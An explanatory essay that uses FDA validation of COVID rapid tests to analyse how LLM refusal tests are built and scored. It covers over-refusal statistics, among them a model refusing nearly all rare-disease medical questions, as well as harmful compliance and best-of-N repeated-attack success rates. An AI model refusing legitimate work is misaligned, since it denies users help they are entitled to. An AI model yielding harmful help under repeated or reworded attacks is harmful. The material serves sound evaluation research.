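PCR, the reference laboratory test, copies the virus's genetic material in cycles until there is enough to detect. The more virus a sample contains, the fewer cycles it needs, and this number is called the cycle threshold. Antigen tests easily detect large amounts of virus but often miss small amounts. *Methodological problems of SARS-CoV-2 rapid point-of-care tests when used in mass testing* cites an early review by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. In that review, the tests' average sensitivity was 94.5 percent for samples below 25 cycles and 40.7 percent for samples above.

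In a study with 30 positive samples, a kit with exactly those two rates would detect at least 24 of them about 98 percent of the time if 3 were weak, 84 percent of the time if 6 were weak, and only 6 percent of the time if 15 were weak. A bigger study would not help, since it would only make the tester more certain of whatever answer the mix of samples produces.

That is why FDA wanted 10 to 20 percent of stored samples to be weak positives. In 2020 it gave a sample that took more than 30 PCR cycles to detect as an example of a weak positive. The 2021 antigen template instead counts a sample as weak if its cycle count is within three of the average at the detection limit of the PCR test being used. FDA also told test makers not to use a rapid antigen test to find participants, because that would select people with strong positives. The equivalent mistake in a refusal test would be to build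 the harmful set from requests that an earlier model had refused.

A hospital study shows how much a maker could gain by breaking these rules. *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission Control Measures in the Emergency Department* reports that a rapid test had a sensitivity of 43.9 percent in 899 patients without COVID-19 symptoms. Counting only infections that PCR found within 30 cycles left out the weakest positives and raised the sensitivity to 80.4 percent, just above the US minimum.

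Symptoms matter for a similar reason. FDA wanted studies of home kits that anyone could use once, with or without symptoms, to include both groups, with at least 10 infected people without symptoms. But the 80 percent minimum applied to the study as a whole. A kit that detected 19 of 20 infections in people with symptoms and 5 of 10 in people without would detect 24 of 30, exactly 80 percent, and pass, much as a model can pass the Chinese test while answering every question that promotes terrorism. A separate minimum for the smaller group would need far more than 10 people, because 8 detections out of 10 have a lower confidence bound of only 44 percent.

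The 70 percent bound for repeat testing doesn't solve this problem, because it allows only for chance in a sample of people with symptoms, not for differences in how well the kit works in anyone else. FDA evidently saw the gap. If a maker hadn't studied people without symptoms, FDA authorised the test on condition that the maker do so later, generally with at least 20 infected people who had no symptoms, and reserved the right to withdraw the claim if the results were poor.

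### How the tests did later

Rapid antigen tests did much worse in people without symptoms. The latest Cochrane review, *Rapid, point-of-care antigen tests for diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Dinnes, Berhane and colleagues, 2025), combined 146 groups in which all or most people had no symptoms and found an average sensitivity of 55.0 percent and specificity of 99.5 percent. In three of the four screening settings it examined, sensitivity was only 41 to 42 percent. When used as their makers instructed, the 14 brands with enough data to average had average sensitivities from 36.3 to 78.8 percent, so none reached 80 percent.

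The review is an imperfect test of the American rule because most of the studies took place in Europe, some of the 41 kits lacked FDA authorisation, and the review counted single tests, whereas the agency came to recommend repeat testing for people without symptoms. Its results still differ widely from the figures American buyers could read about their kits. *The Impact of Repeating COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Tests on Prevalence Boundary Performance* lists the sensitivities of three popular home tests at authorisation, all between 83 and 85 percent.

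Kits that the FDA had authorised held up better when researchers compared studies done under similar conditions. *FDA Rapid Antigen COVID Tests Hold Up After Approval* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2025) summarises a review of nine brands, with 13 studies from before authorisation and 26 from afterwards that followed the makers' instructions. Average accuracy barely changed, although two widely used brands had clearly lower sensitivity in the later studies. In a correction that added three overlooked studies, Damkjær, Laursen and Elkjaer (2026) put the average difference in sensitivity at 1.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. They also found that 75 percent of the authorised brands had no later study. However, in *Accuracy of package inserts of SARS-CoV-2 rapid antigen tests*, Bigio, MacLean and colleagues (2023) warned that makers' leaflets may overstate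 sensitivity.

These reviews suggest that the small samples did less harm than one might expect, at least for the brands that were checked. The large drop came when people used the tests on a different population. According to Innolitics (2025), which summarises such clearances, the evidence for Abbott's BinaxNOW test included one study of 309 people and another of 5,609 people without symptoms by the time it received ordinary clearance in June 2025. The clearance covered only people with symptoms.

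### What carries over to refusals

A missed infection corresponds to harmful compliance and a false alarm to over-refusal, so the same arithmetic applies, including the effect of rarity. If 50 people in 10,000 are infected, a kit that just meets both American minimums detects 40 of them and gives 199 false alarms. If 50 requests in 10,000 are harmful, a model that just meets both Chinese limits refuses about 48 of them and about 498 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its refusals are mistakes, even though it meets the limit on over-refusal.

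The choice of limits is harder to apply to chatbots. The FDA allowed tests to miss up to 20 percent of infections but to give false alarms for no more than 2 percent of uninfected people. That makes sense if a person who gets a wrong negative can test again two days later. With a chatbot, false alarms are the easier error to correct, because a wrongly refused user can try again, while harmful help can't be taken back. Retesting also gives the tester another chance to catch the virus, whereas repeating a request gives an attacker another chance to get harmful help.

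Tests of AI refusals should copy FDA's rule on retesting. When a kit and PCR disagree, the maker may run a second PCR test on the sample, but FDA doesn't let the result change the official figures. Retesting only the disagreements could remove errors from the count but never add any. An AI developer would improve its score in the same way by reviewing only the responses counted as failures and reclassifying some as acceptable.

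The comparison with COVID-19 tests breaks down because people can deliberately work around a model's refusals, whereas viruses don't mutate by design. Viruses do change, and FDA recommended that test makers check for new mutations at least monthly and assess any relevant one that appeared in more than 5 percent of recent genetic sequences. In December 2021, BioWorld reported, the agency warned that antigen tests might be less sensitive to the Omicron variant. However, Drain, Bemer and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of 2 Rapid Antigen Tests During 3 Phases of SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, found little change. Among 802 adults with symptoms, two tests detected 81 to 91 percent of infections in each of three phases of the epidemic. Someone who wants harmful help can read the refusal, reword the request and share whatever works, so requests that get past a model may become more common because they work,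 and a failure rate measured on last month's requests doesn't account for that.

The reference standard is also firmer in medicine, although someone still has to decide what counts as a positive. PCR can find traces of the virus weeks after an infection, and *Methodological problems of SARS-CoV-2 rapid point-of-care tests when used in mass testing* notes that there is no reference standard for whether someone is contagious. Once a positive has been defined, a laboratory can settle most cases. There is no equivalent test for whether a model should answer a question about separatism, which a Chinese regulator may want refused and a European one answered. If two testers follow different policies, the same model can pass one test and fail the other without either tester having made a mistake.

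## One model, several prompt sets: an audit of 21 models

Two testers who agree on policy can also reach opposite verdicts if they use different prompts. Meta's Llama-3-8B, released in 2024, refused 11.12 percent of the harmless prompts in one widely used set, 4.22 percent in a second and 2.80 percent in a third. Under a 5 percent limit on over-refusal, it would fail on the first set and pass on the other two.

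These figures come from *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit by Alif Al Hasan and Sumon Biswas of Case Western Reserve University. They gave four sets of English prompts to 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and collected more than 7.1 million responses. Two other language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, graded each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Unlike the Chinese standard, the audit doesn't count a safe answer to a harmful prompt as a failure.

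### Four results for one model

| Prompt set | Harmless prompts | Number | Llama-3-8B refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups | 125,279 | 17.08% |
| OR-Bench | Machine-written requests that sound risky | 80,359 | 11.12% |
| XSTest | Hand-written questions that resemble unsafe ones | 250 | 4.22% |
| BOLD | Openings of Wikipedia sentences, mostly about people | 7,201 | 2.80% |

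Chance can't explain the gap between OR-Bench and BOLD, where the margins of error are well under half a percentage point. Which test set draws more refusals also depends on the model. Llama-3-8B refused more often on OR-Bench than on XSTest, but Teuken-7B, a European model, refused 4.62 percent on OR-Bench and 11.11 percent on XSTest. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused 40.70 percent on OR-Bench and only 1.56 percent on XSTest. The results table lists 22 models, one more than the paper counts. Eight of them refused more than 5 percent of prompts on OR-Bench, but only Llama-2-7B did on BOLD.

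Llama-3-8B's pass on XSTest is doubtful. No whole number of refusals out of 250 safe prompts gives 4.22 percent, but 19 out of 450 does, and XSTest has 450 prompts when the unsafe ones are included. If the paper divided by the wrong total and all 19 refusals were of safe prompts, the true rate is 7.6 percent and the model fails. Even if 4.22 percent is right, the paper's confidence interval extends to 6.7 percent, so the model would fail a rule that applies the limit to the upper confidence bound.

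### What XSTest and OR-Bench represent

Neither set is a sample of what people ask chatbots. Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest specifically to find models that react to alarming words and ignore their meaning. Its 250 safe prompts are split evenly among ten types, such as words with two meanings, violence in video games, historical events and private details of fictional characters. The researchers point out that some types are much more realistic than others. Programmers do ask how to kill a Python process, but few people ask for James Bond's social security number.

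Giving every prompt type the same weight can determine whether a model passes. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts, or 6.4 percent, which fails a 5 percent limit. Thirteen of those refusals were to prompts about the private details of fictional characters. It fully refused only 1.3 percent of the other 225 prompts. Röttger and colleagues say that XSTest has "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one doesn't show that the model will do well elsewhere.

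*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is much larger because language models wrote it. The researchers had Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, write about 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and then rewrite each one as five harmless requests that a chatbot might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten requests were safe. The researchers chose this method because random samples of ordinary prompts produce very few refusals. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it probably makes the failure rate on OR-Bench far higher than in ordinary use.

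The benchmark also has a hard set of 1,319 prompts, which Cui and colleagues selected because at least three large models had refused them. Llama-3-8B refused 69.3 percent of this set and 6.8 percent of the full set. The audit's figure of 11.12 percent is also for the full set, but the audit used a language model to grade responses, whereas Cui and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases. A 5 percent limit on refusals in the hard set would mainly test whether a model's refusals differ from those of the models used to select the prompts.

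People also disagree about whether those prompts are harmless. Two experts who checked the hard set for Cui and colleagues flagged only 38 prompts. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed a tenth of the hard set to 20 volunteers in *ORFuzz*, the majority judged about half of those prompts harmful. Almost all the volunteers objected to a question about expressing controversial opinions online while avoiding detection, which a dissident might have good reasons to ask. The volunteers may have been too strict, but if they were right, a model that refused half of the hard set might have made no mistakes.

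### The same problem in newer models

The audit's models all date from early 2025 or before, but the choice of prompts matters at least as much for a current model. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, on eight sets of legitimate medical questions. The model refused 8.0 percent of one set of specialist questions with images, 17.4 percent of a set of medical licensing questions and 99.4 percent of a set on diagnosing rare diseases. The refusals on six of the sets add up to the paper's total of 1,945, so the model refused no questions in the other two, both on radiology images.

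Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4 percent of the questions in any of the text sets. Okonkwo and colleagues tested the models through the developers' APIs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the questions that Fable 5's safeguards block, but the researchers found no sign of this. Users would see fewer refusals where this fallback works.

### From test rates to the rate in use

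If a tester knows the failure rate on each type of prompt, and how common each type is in use, a weighted average gives the failure rate in use:

$$R = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of type *k* among the requests in use, and $r_k$ is the model's failure rate on that type. The shares include only harmless requests for over-refusal and only harmful requests for harmful compliance.

The licensing questions are an example with two types of prompt, because Step 1 of the exam covers basic science and the later steps cover clinical practice. By the shares Okonkwo and colleagues report, Fable 5 refused 205 of 679 Step 1 questions, or 30.2 percent, and 17 of 594 later ones, or 2.9 percent. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gets questions like these, 5 percent of them about basic science. Its over-refusal rate is 0.05 × 30.2 + 0.95 × 2.9, or about 4.2 percent, which meets a 5 percent limit.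 At a medical school where 90 percent of the questions are about basic science, the rate is 27.5 percent. Neither rate is close to the published average of 17.4 percent. The model meets the limit only if basic science makes up less than about 8 percent of the questions.

A type of request that is missing from the test can add anything from zero to its full share of use to the overall failure rate. Suppose the test covers 95 percent of the harmless requests and finds a failure rate of 2 percent. The overall rate is then 1.9 percent if the model never refuses the remaining 5 percent, and 6.9 percent if it always does. Adding more prompts of the tested types cannot narrow that range. A 1 percent limit on harmful compliance is even easier to exceed, since a missing type that makes up just over 1 percent of harmful requests could do so alone.

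Reweighting also requires the test prompts of each type to be about as hard as the real ones, and a shared label doesn't guarantee that. In OR-Bench's "illegal" category, Llama-3-8B refused 19.3 percent of the prompts in the full set and 76.5 percent of those in the hard set. Reweighting can correct for having too many prompts about crime, but not for having selected the ones that models refuse.

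Finer prompt types help, as long as each has enough prompts. In the audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61 percent of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall but 16.32 percent of those that mentioned Jewish people, so a Jewish community group could expect about twice the average rate on such prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas use a version of the weighting formula to compare refusal rates across the groups mentioned in prompts, because a group that appears in more harmful prompts would otherwise seem to attract more refusals. For Llama-3-8B, this correction changes any group's refusal rate by at most 1.16 percentage points.

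Weighting the rates also requires knowing how common each kind of request is in actual use, and usually only the developer sees real requests. A weighted rate for harmful compliance will probably go out of date sooner than one for over-refusal, because people reword harmful requests that a model refuses.

Uneven weights also make a sample less informative. A common approximation for the effective sample size, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

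$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2},$$

where $v_i$ is the weight of prompt *i*, its type's share in use divided by its share in the test. Suppose a tester has 270 clinical prompts and 30 on basic science, but the medical school's mix is the reverse. Each clinical prompt then has a weight of 1/9 and each basic science prompt a weight of 9. The effective sample size is only 37. If the model refuses none of the 300 prompts, the upper confidence bound on its over-refusal rate is about 8 percent, not 1 percent. The tester would do better to estimate the shares first and draw the prompts to match.

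### Where the graders agreed

Even with the prompts and weights fixed, the measured rate can depend on the grader. The correlation between the rates from the audit's two graders was 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. They put Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal on ToxiGen at 8.61 and 8.71 percent. One grader put the same model's harmful compliance at 0.11 percent and the other at 1.12 percent, so the model would pass or fail a 1 percent limit depending on which grader the tester used.

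Al Hasan and Biswas found that the disagreements mostly involved responses that contained a disclaimer or helped only indirectly. It is easier to see whether a model has refused than whether its help is harmful. One of the two researchers also checked 50 XSTest responses on which the graders disagreed, and agreed with the Llama grader 47 times and the Qwen grader 41 times. If all three used the same labels, those counts should add up to at most 50, because a person can't agree with both graders when they disagree. The paper also reports elsewhere that the graders agreed perfectly on XSTest, so this check is of little use in deciding which one to trust.

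### Do the two errors trade off?

The audit found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance, and describes the two as "effectively orthogonal". *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) reports a similar correlation, −0.10, for 72 models, some as recent as GPT-5.4, controlling a simulated hospital robot. Cui and colleagues, however, found that among 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, as one would expect of more cautious models. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both orderings were identical.

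The signs differ because Cui and colleagues compared two refusal rates, whereas the later studies compared two error rates. Refusing more harmful prompts means complying with fewer, so 0.89 becomes −0.89 when both rates are error rates. The remaining disagreement is over whether the trade-off is strong or almost absent.

Some of the difference comes from definitions. Cui and colleagues counted any answer to a harmful prompt as acceptance, and Llama-3.1-8B accepted 9.0 percent. The audit counted only unsafe answers, and the model's rate on OR-Bench's harmful prompts was 0.46 percent. A model can improve on the audit's measure by answering more carefully, without refusing more often. The 0.89 figure is also based on the hard set of harmless prompts, which exaggerates differences in caution.

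The audit's figure also depends heavily on Airavata, which did badly on both measures, with 40.70 percent over-refusal and 11.70 percent harmful compliance. Without it, the correlation in the published table is about −0.4. The rank correlation across all the models, which is the measure the other two studies use, is about −0.3. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero, but they are weak evidence that the two errors are independent.

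The main explanation is probably that models differ in skill as well as caution. Greater caution reduces harmful compliance but increases over-refusal, which makes the correlation between the two errors negative. Greater skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones reduces both errors, which makes the correlation positive. These effects can cancel out in a mixed group of models. Models from one developer tend to be closer in skill, which should make the trade-off easier to see. Nakao and Takemoto found correlations of −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models. Between the March 2023 and January 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, refusals on OR-Bench's hard set fell from 57.4 to 12.7 percent, while acceptance of harmful prompts rose from 5.3 to 37.9 percent.

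Experiments on single models show the trade-off most directly. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse manipulative political requests. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three broader tests fell from 26.26 to 0.14 percent, but its over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2 to 74 percent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect when strengthening the patterns of internal activity that make a model refuse. Refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the gap between the two rates was widest at intermediate strengths.

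Training can also improve skill. When López-Ávila and colleagues added pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests to the training data, refusal of the harmless requests in a separate set of pairs fell from 32.94 to 4.16 percent, while refusal of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88 to 87.72 percent.

Even among recent models, those that refuse more often aren't necessarily better at telling dangerous requests from benign ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein design requests. The requests came in groups of three that set the same kind of task for a benign, a borderline and a potentially dangerous target protein. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. The study also calculated Youden's J, here the refusal rate on dangerous targets minus the rate on benign ones. A model that refuses at random scores zero. Grok 4.20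 had the highest score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dangerous targets.

### Setting the two limits together

A simple model shows how much skill a pair of limits demands. Suppose a chatbot gives each request a danger score and refuses those above some threshold. Suppose also that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves with the same spread, whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart. The threshold represents caution, and *d* represents skill. To keep over-refusal at or below *a* and harmful compliance at or below *b*, the chatbot needs

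$$d \ge z_{1-a} + z_{1-b},$$

where $z_q$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *q* of the area below it. Limits of 5 percent on both errors require a separation of 1.645 + 1.645, or 3.29. A chatbot with exactly that separation can meet both limits at only one threshold. If its developer raises the threshold to halve over-refusal to 2.5 percent, harmful compliance rises to 9.2 percent. Tightening the limit on harmful compliance to 1 percent raises the required separation to 3.97.

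The separation depends on the prompts as well as the chatbot. Harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones bring the curves together, so limits that are easy to meet with blunt questions may be impossible to meet with OR-Bench's hard set. A tester should choose both prompt sets before choosing the limits, and try them on several existing models. On the full OR-Bench, 8 of the 22 models in the audit's table have over-refusal and harmful-compliance rates at or below 5 percent, so limits of 5 percent are achievable on those prompts. Each limit catches six models that the other would miss, and the remaining two models fail both.

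The tester must also run both prompt sets on the same version of the model with the same settings. Cui and colleagues found that adding a system prompt about being helpful and safe made GPT-3.5 refuse about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 55 points more of the harmless ones. A developer who used that system prompt only for the harmful prompts might meet both limits with a model that can't meet them at the same time.

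## Repeated and reworded requests

A typical refusal test sends each prompt once and grades the answer. But the same model can refuse a request once and help with it the next time, because it writes a response piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from several candidates with different probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks unlikely candidates, and a number called the seed fixes the random draws.

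In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) directly calculated the probability of reaching harmful text for four models and 100 harmful behaviours. They mapped out possible continuations and had a grader label where each one ended up. They found that a model can return a refusal while a harmful answer remains quite likely.

One answer per prompt is enough to estimate how often a model fails on a single request, but it can't show whether the model fails occasionally on many prompts or often on a few. That difference determines how much repeating a request raises the chance of a failure.

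### How often the answer changes

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The grade varied across tries for 18.4 percent of prompts with Gemma 3 12B, and for 26 to 28 percent with each of the other three models.

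Temperature explains part of this variation. Over five seeds, 9.5 percent of prompts changed grade at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely next token, and 19.6 percent changed at temperature 1. Larsen suspects that small numerical differences in the hardware cause the changes at temperature 0.

These figures overstate how often a model switches between refusing and doing harm. They include changes from refusal to partial help, and the least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. Grading errors also show up as changes. If a grader mislabelled one answer in a hundred at random, about 18 percent of perfectly stable prompts would seem to change at least once in 20 tries.

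A single answer matched the most common grade for 92.4 percent of the prompts. Three answers raised that to 95.0 percent and ten to 97.8 percent. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, which is good advice for a tester who wants to know which prompts fail. A tester who only wants the average failure rate should test more prompts instead of collecting extra answers to each one, because mistakes about individual prompts partly cancel out in the average.

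The same reasoning casts doubt on a result from Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. The method, APST, draws on stress tests of electronic parts. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts, five for each of 18 kinds of risk. In a short test with three answers per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. In a long test with 100 answers per prompt at the same temperature, Gemma failed 19.5 percent of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8 percent, a 2.5-fold difference.

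The extra tries can't explain this, because three answers per prompt and 100 answers per prompt estimate the same average. Scoring explains some of it, because the short test gives half a point to an answer that doesn't clearly refuse but isn't harmful either, while the long test counts it as a failure. But applying the short test's scoring to the long test's labels gives 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS, still too far below the published scores to be chance. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the grading.

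The long test's results also depend on how it defines failure. Only 5.4 percent of Gemma's answers and 1.3 percent of GPT-OSS's were harmful, and most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish. Depending on the definition, Gemma fails between 2.5 and 11 times as often as GPT-OSS.

The extra tries show how many prompts fail at least occasionally, which matters more than the average to someone willing to keep asking. All four models had fewer prompts with no failures in the long test than in the short one.

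### Success within N tries

Suppose prompt *i* gets harmful help with probability $q_i$ on each try. It holds for one try with probability $1-q_i$, and for *N* independent tries with probability $(1-q_i)^N$. Averaging over all *K* prompts gives the share that hold, and the rest is the success within *N* tries:

$$S_N = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-q_i)^N$$

Suppose two models both fail on 1 percent of single tries. In the first, every prompt has a 1 percent chance of getting harmful help on each try, so within 100 tries an attacker succeeds on 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the prompts, or about 63 percent. In the second, 1 percent of prompts always get harmful help and the rest never do, so an attacker succeeds on 1 percent of the prompts regardless of the number of tries.

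These models look the same in a test with one answer per prompt, but running each prompt twice can distinguish them. With 1,000 prompts, the first model would fail at least once on about 20 and almost never fail twice on the same prompt. The second would fail both times on about 10.

These are the two extremes. The function $(1-q)^N$ curves upwards, so its average over the prompts can't be less than its value at the average failure rate $\bar q$. It follows that

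$$\bar q \;\le\; S_N \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar q)^N.$$

A model that fails on exactly 1 percent of single tries can fail at least once in 100 tries on anywhere from 1 to 63 percent of requests.

A tester can also set the limit on $S_N$ itself. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of prompts get harmful help within 100 tries, the tester can draw 299 prompts at random, try each one 100 times and allow no failures, which takes 29,900 answers. Alternatively, the tester can use the upper end of the range, where a single-try rate below about 0.01 percent guarantees the same result. Showing that rate takes about 30,000 different prompts without a failure. Either method needs about a hundred times as many answers as showing a 1 percent limit for single tries.

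The formula assumes independent tries, as when someone opens a new chat each time. Within one conversation, the model's input includes its earlier refusals, which can make another refusal more or less likely.

### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

A tester can avoid so many tries by estimating how $q$ varies between prompts and extrapolating. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SABER. It assumes that the prompts' failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α+β). The table compares one such distribution with the two extremes. All three have an average failure rate of 1 percent on a single try.

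| Tries | Every prompt fails 1% of the time | Beta with α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37% | 1% |

To fit the curve, the tester makes *n* tries on each prompt and counts the failures, $k_i$. One could simply use $k_i/n$ as each prompt's failure probability. But then a prompt that held for all 100 tries would count as unbreakable, and the prediction for 1,000 tries would be too low. SABER allows for luck in the counts. For any α and β, the probability of seeing $k_i$ failures is

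$$\Pr(k_i) = \binom{n}{k_i}\,\frac{B(k_i+\alpha,\; n-k_i+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where *B* is the beta function, a standard function that most statistics software can compute. The program multiplies these probabilities over all prompts and searches for the α and β that make the product largest.

For large *N*, success within *N* tries is then approximately

$$S_N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

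where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. Ten times as many tries multiply the share of prompts that still hold by $10^{-\alpha}$, so a larger α means faster growth. (One passage of the paper has this the wrong way round.) The version that worked best starts from the measured success within *n* tries and uses only α:

$$S_N \approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted α was 0.37. If 25 percent of the prompts still resist the attack after 100 tries, then 25 × 0.1^0.37, or 10.7 percent, should still resist after 1,000, for an attack success rate of 89.3 percent. The paper's prediction for this attack was 89.4 percent, and the actual rate was 92.6 percent.

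Feng and colleagues knew the true figures because they had made 10,000 tries on each of 159 harmful requests. They used all twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two models and two graders. SABER's predictions of success within 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the simple method that uses $k_i/n$. In a simulation with 10,000 tries in total, the estimate of α was most precise with 1,000 prompts and 10 tries each, so here too new prompts improved the estimate more than many repeats did.

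The experiments also show that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of tries. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another on the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth.

SABER mostly errs in the wrong direction for a pass mark. It underestimated the risk in nine of the twelve combinations, by as much as 6 points, and overestimated it in two. The Beta curve passed the researchers' statistical check in nine combinations. In the others, it probably didn't fit because too many prompts were broken on almost every attempt or almost none. The curve also doesn't allow for prompts that can never be broken, so the formula predicts that every prompt will eventually be broken. The paper offers a correction in which the success rate levels off at the share of prompts that can be broken.

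A bigger problem for certification is that nobody has shown that the method works at the success rates a regulator would want to verify, something like 1 percent. Every attack in the study succeeded on at least 72 percent of the requests within 1,000 tries. If no try succeeds, the best-fitting α is zero, and the formula predicts that more tries will never succeed. The tester then has to use a confidence bound instead.

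### Bounds on the first failure

The number of tries until the first unsafe answer also describes this risk. Success within *N* tries is the share of prompts for which this number is at most *N*. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025; AISTATS 2026), Davidov, Feldman and colleagues give each new prompt a lower bound on that number. They design the bounds so that, for about 90 percent of prompts, the first unsafe answer comes no earlier than the bound.

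The researchers first train a program to predict, from a prompt's text, how many tries the prompt will last before it fails. The predictions may be poor, so the researchers check them on a separate set of prompts and adjust the bounds on the number of tries until an estimated 10 percent of prompts or fewer fail before reaching them. Many prompts don't fail before the testing budget runs out. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and the same solution is used here, which is to give extra weight to the prompts that the tester followed for long enough.

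This guarantee requires the new prompts to come from the same distribution as the tested ones but, unlike the formula for $S_N$, doesn't require independent tries. In an experiment with 99,442 sentence openings and about 30 million responses from Llama 3.2 1B, the bounds held for close to the intended 90 percent of prompts. A classifier labeled which responses were toxic, and the researchers treated its labels as correct.

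Davidov and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to the set of prompts as a whole. The 10 percent of prompts that fail early could all be about the same subject, and the bounds would then be nearly useless for that subject.

A tester concerned about particular prompts can estimate the refusal rate for each one separately. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, start with a Beta distribution for each rate and update it after every answer. If the starting distribution is Beta(α, β), after *r* refusals in *n* tries it becomes Beta(α + *r*, β + *n* − *r*).

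Suppose a tester starts by treating every refusal rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely for a given prompt. After the model refuses once in one try, the probability that its refusal rate exceeds 95 percent is about 10 percent. That probability rises to 43 percent after ten refusals in ten tries, and to 93 percent after 50 in 50.

Kher and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o mini with 100 harmful prompts. The model refused most of the prompts more than 95 percent of the time, but the number it refused that reliably was almost certainly lower than a single run had suggested. They also estimated a 90 percent probability that at least one prompt had a refusal rate below 2 percent. Such a prompt would barely change the average over 100 prompts, but anyone who found it could get harmful help almost every time.

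The method can also choose which prompt to try next, based on where another answer would be most informative. With a threshold of 95 percent, this did not reduce the number of answers needed for the harmful prompts, because confirming that each reliable prompt is above the threshold takes many tries. With thresholds of 80 percent or lower, it reduced the number of answers needed by 54 to 84 percent. All of these estimates describe only the 100 prompts in the test, not the requests that someone else might send.

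### Harmless requests in other words

People often rephrase a request after a refusal. The formula for $S_N$ still applies to rewordings if the tester can draw them at random from those ordinary users would write. Each $q_i$ then becomes a request's average failure rate over its wordings.

The effect of wording on over-refusal varies widely between models. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested 200 requests that began with a line about a lawyer, then reworded only that line. A Llama model refused 11 requests with one wording and 12 with the other. Apertus, another model, went from 34 refusals to 57, or from 17 to 28.5 percent. Under a 20 percent limit on refusals, Apertus would pass with one wording and fail with the other.

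The effect of wording also depends on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) varied how strongly a prompt insisted on an answer. When asked to judge whether a text was offensive, models refused more often if the prompt left them free not to answer. Llama-3-8B refused 54.64 percent of the time with that wording. When the task was to judge how two sentences relate logically, the wording made little or no difference.

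Two models with the same over-refusal rate can also differ in how consistently they refuse. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five rewordings of each of 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal tests, which left about 10,000 prompts after filtering. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused just under 4.7 percent, so both would pass a 5 percent limit. The researchers then scored how differently each model processed the prompts it refused and the most similar prompts it answered. By this measure, 40.88 percent of Mistral's refusals were seriously inconsistent, compared with 0.40 percent of Qwen's.

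That measure is rather indirect, because it depends on how the model processes the words internally, and the most similar answered prompt may not be a rewording of the same request. A tester could more simply report the share of requests for which the model refuses some wordings and answers others. The filter also kept prompts with middling risk scores, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable.

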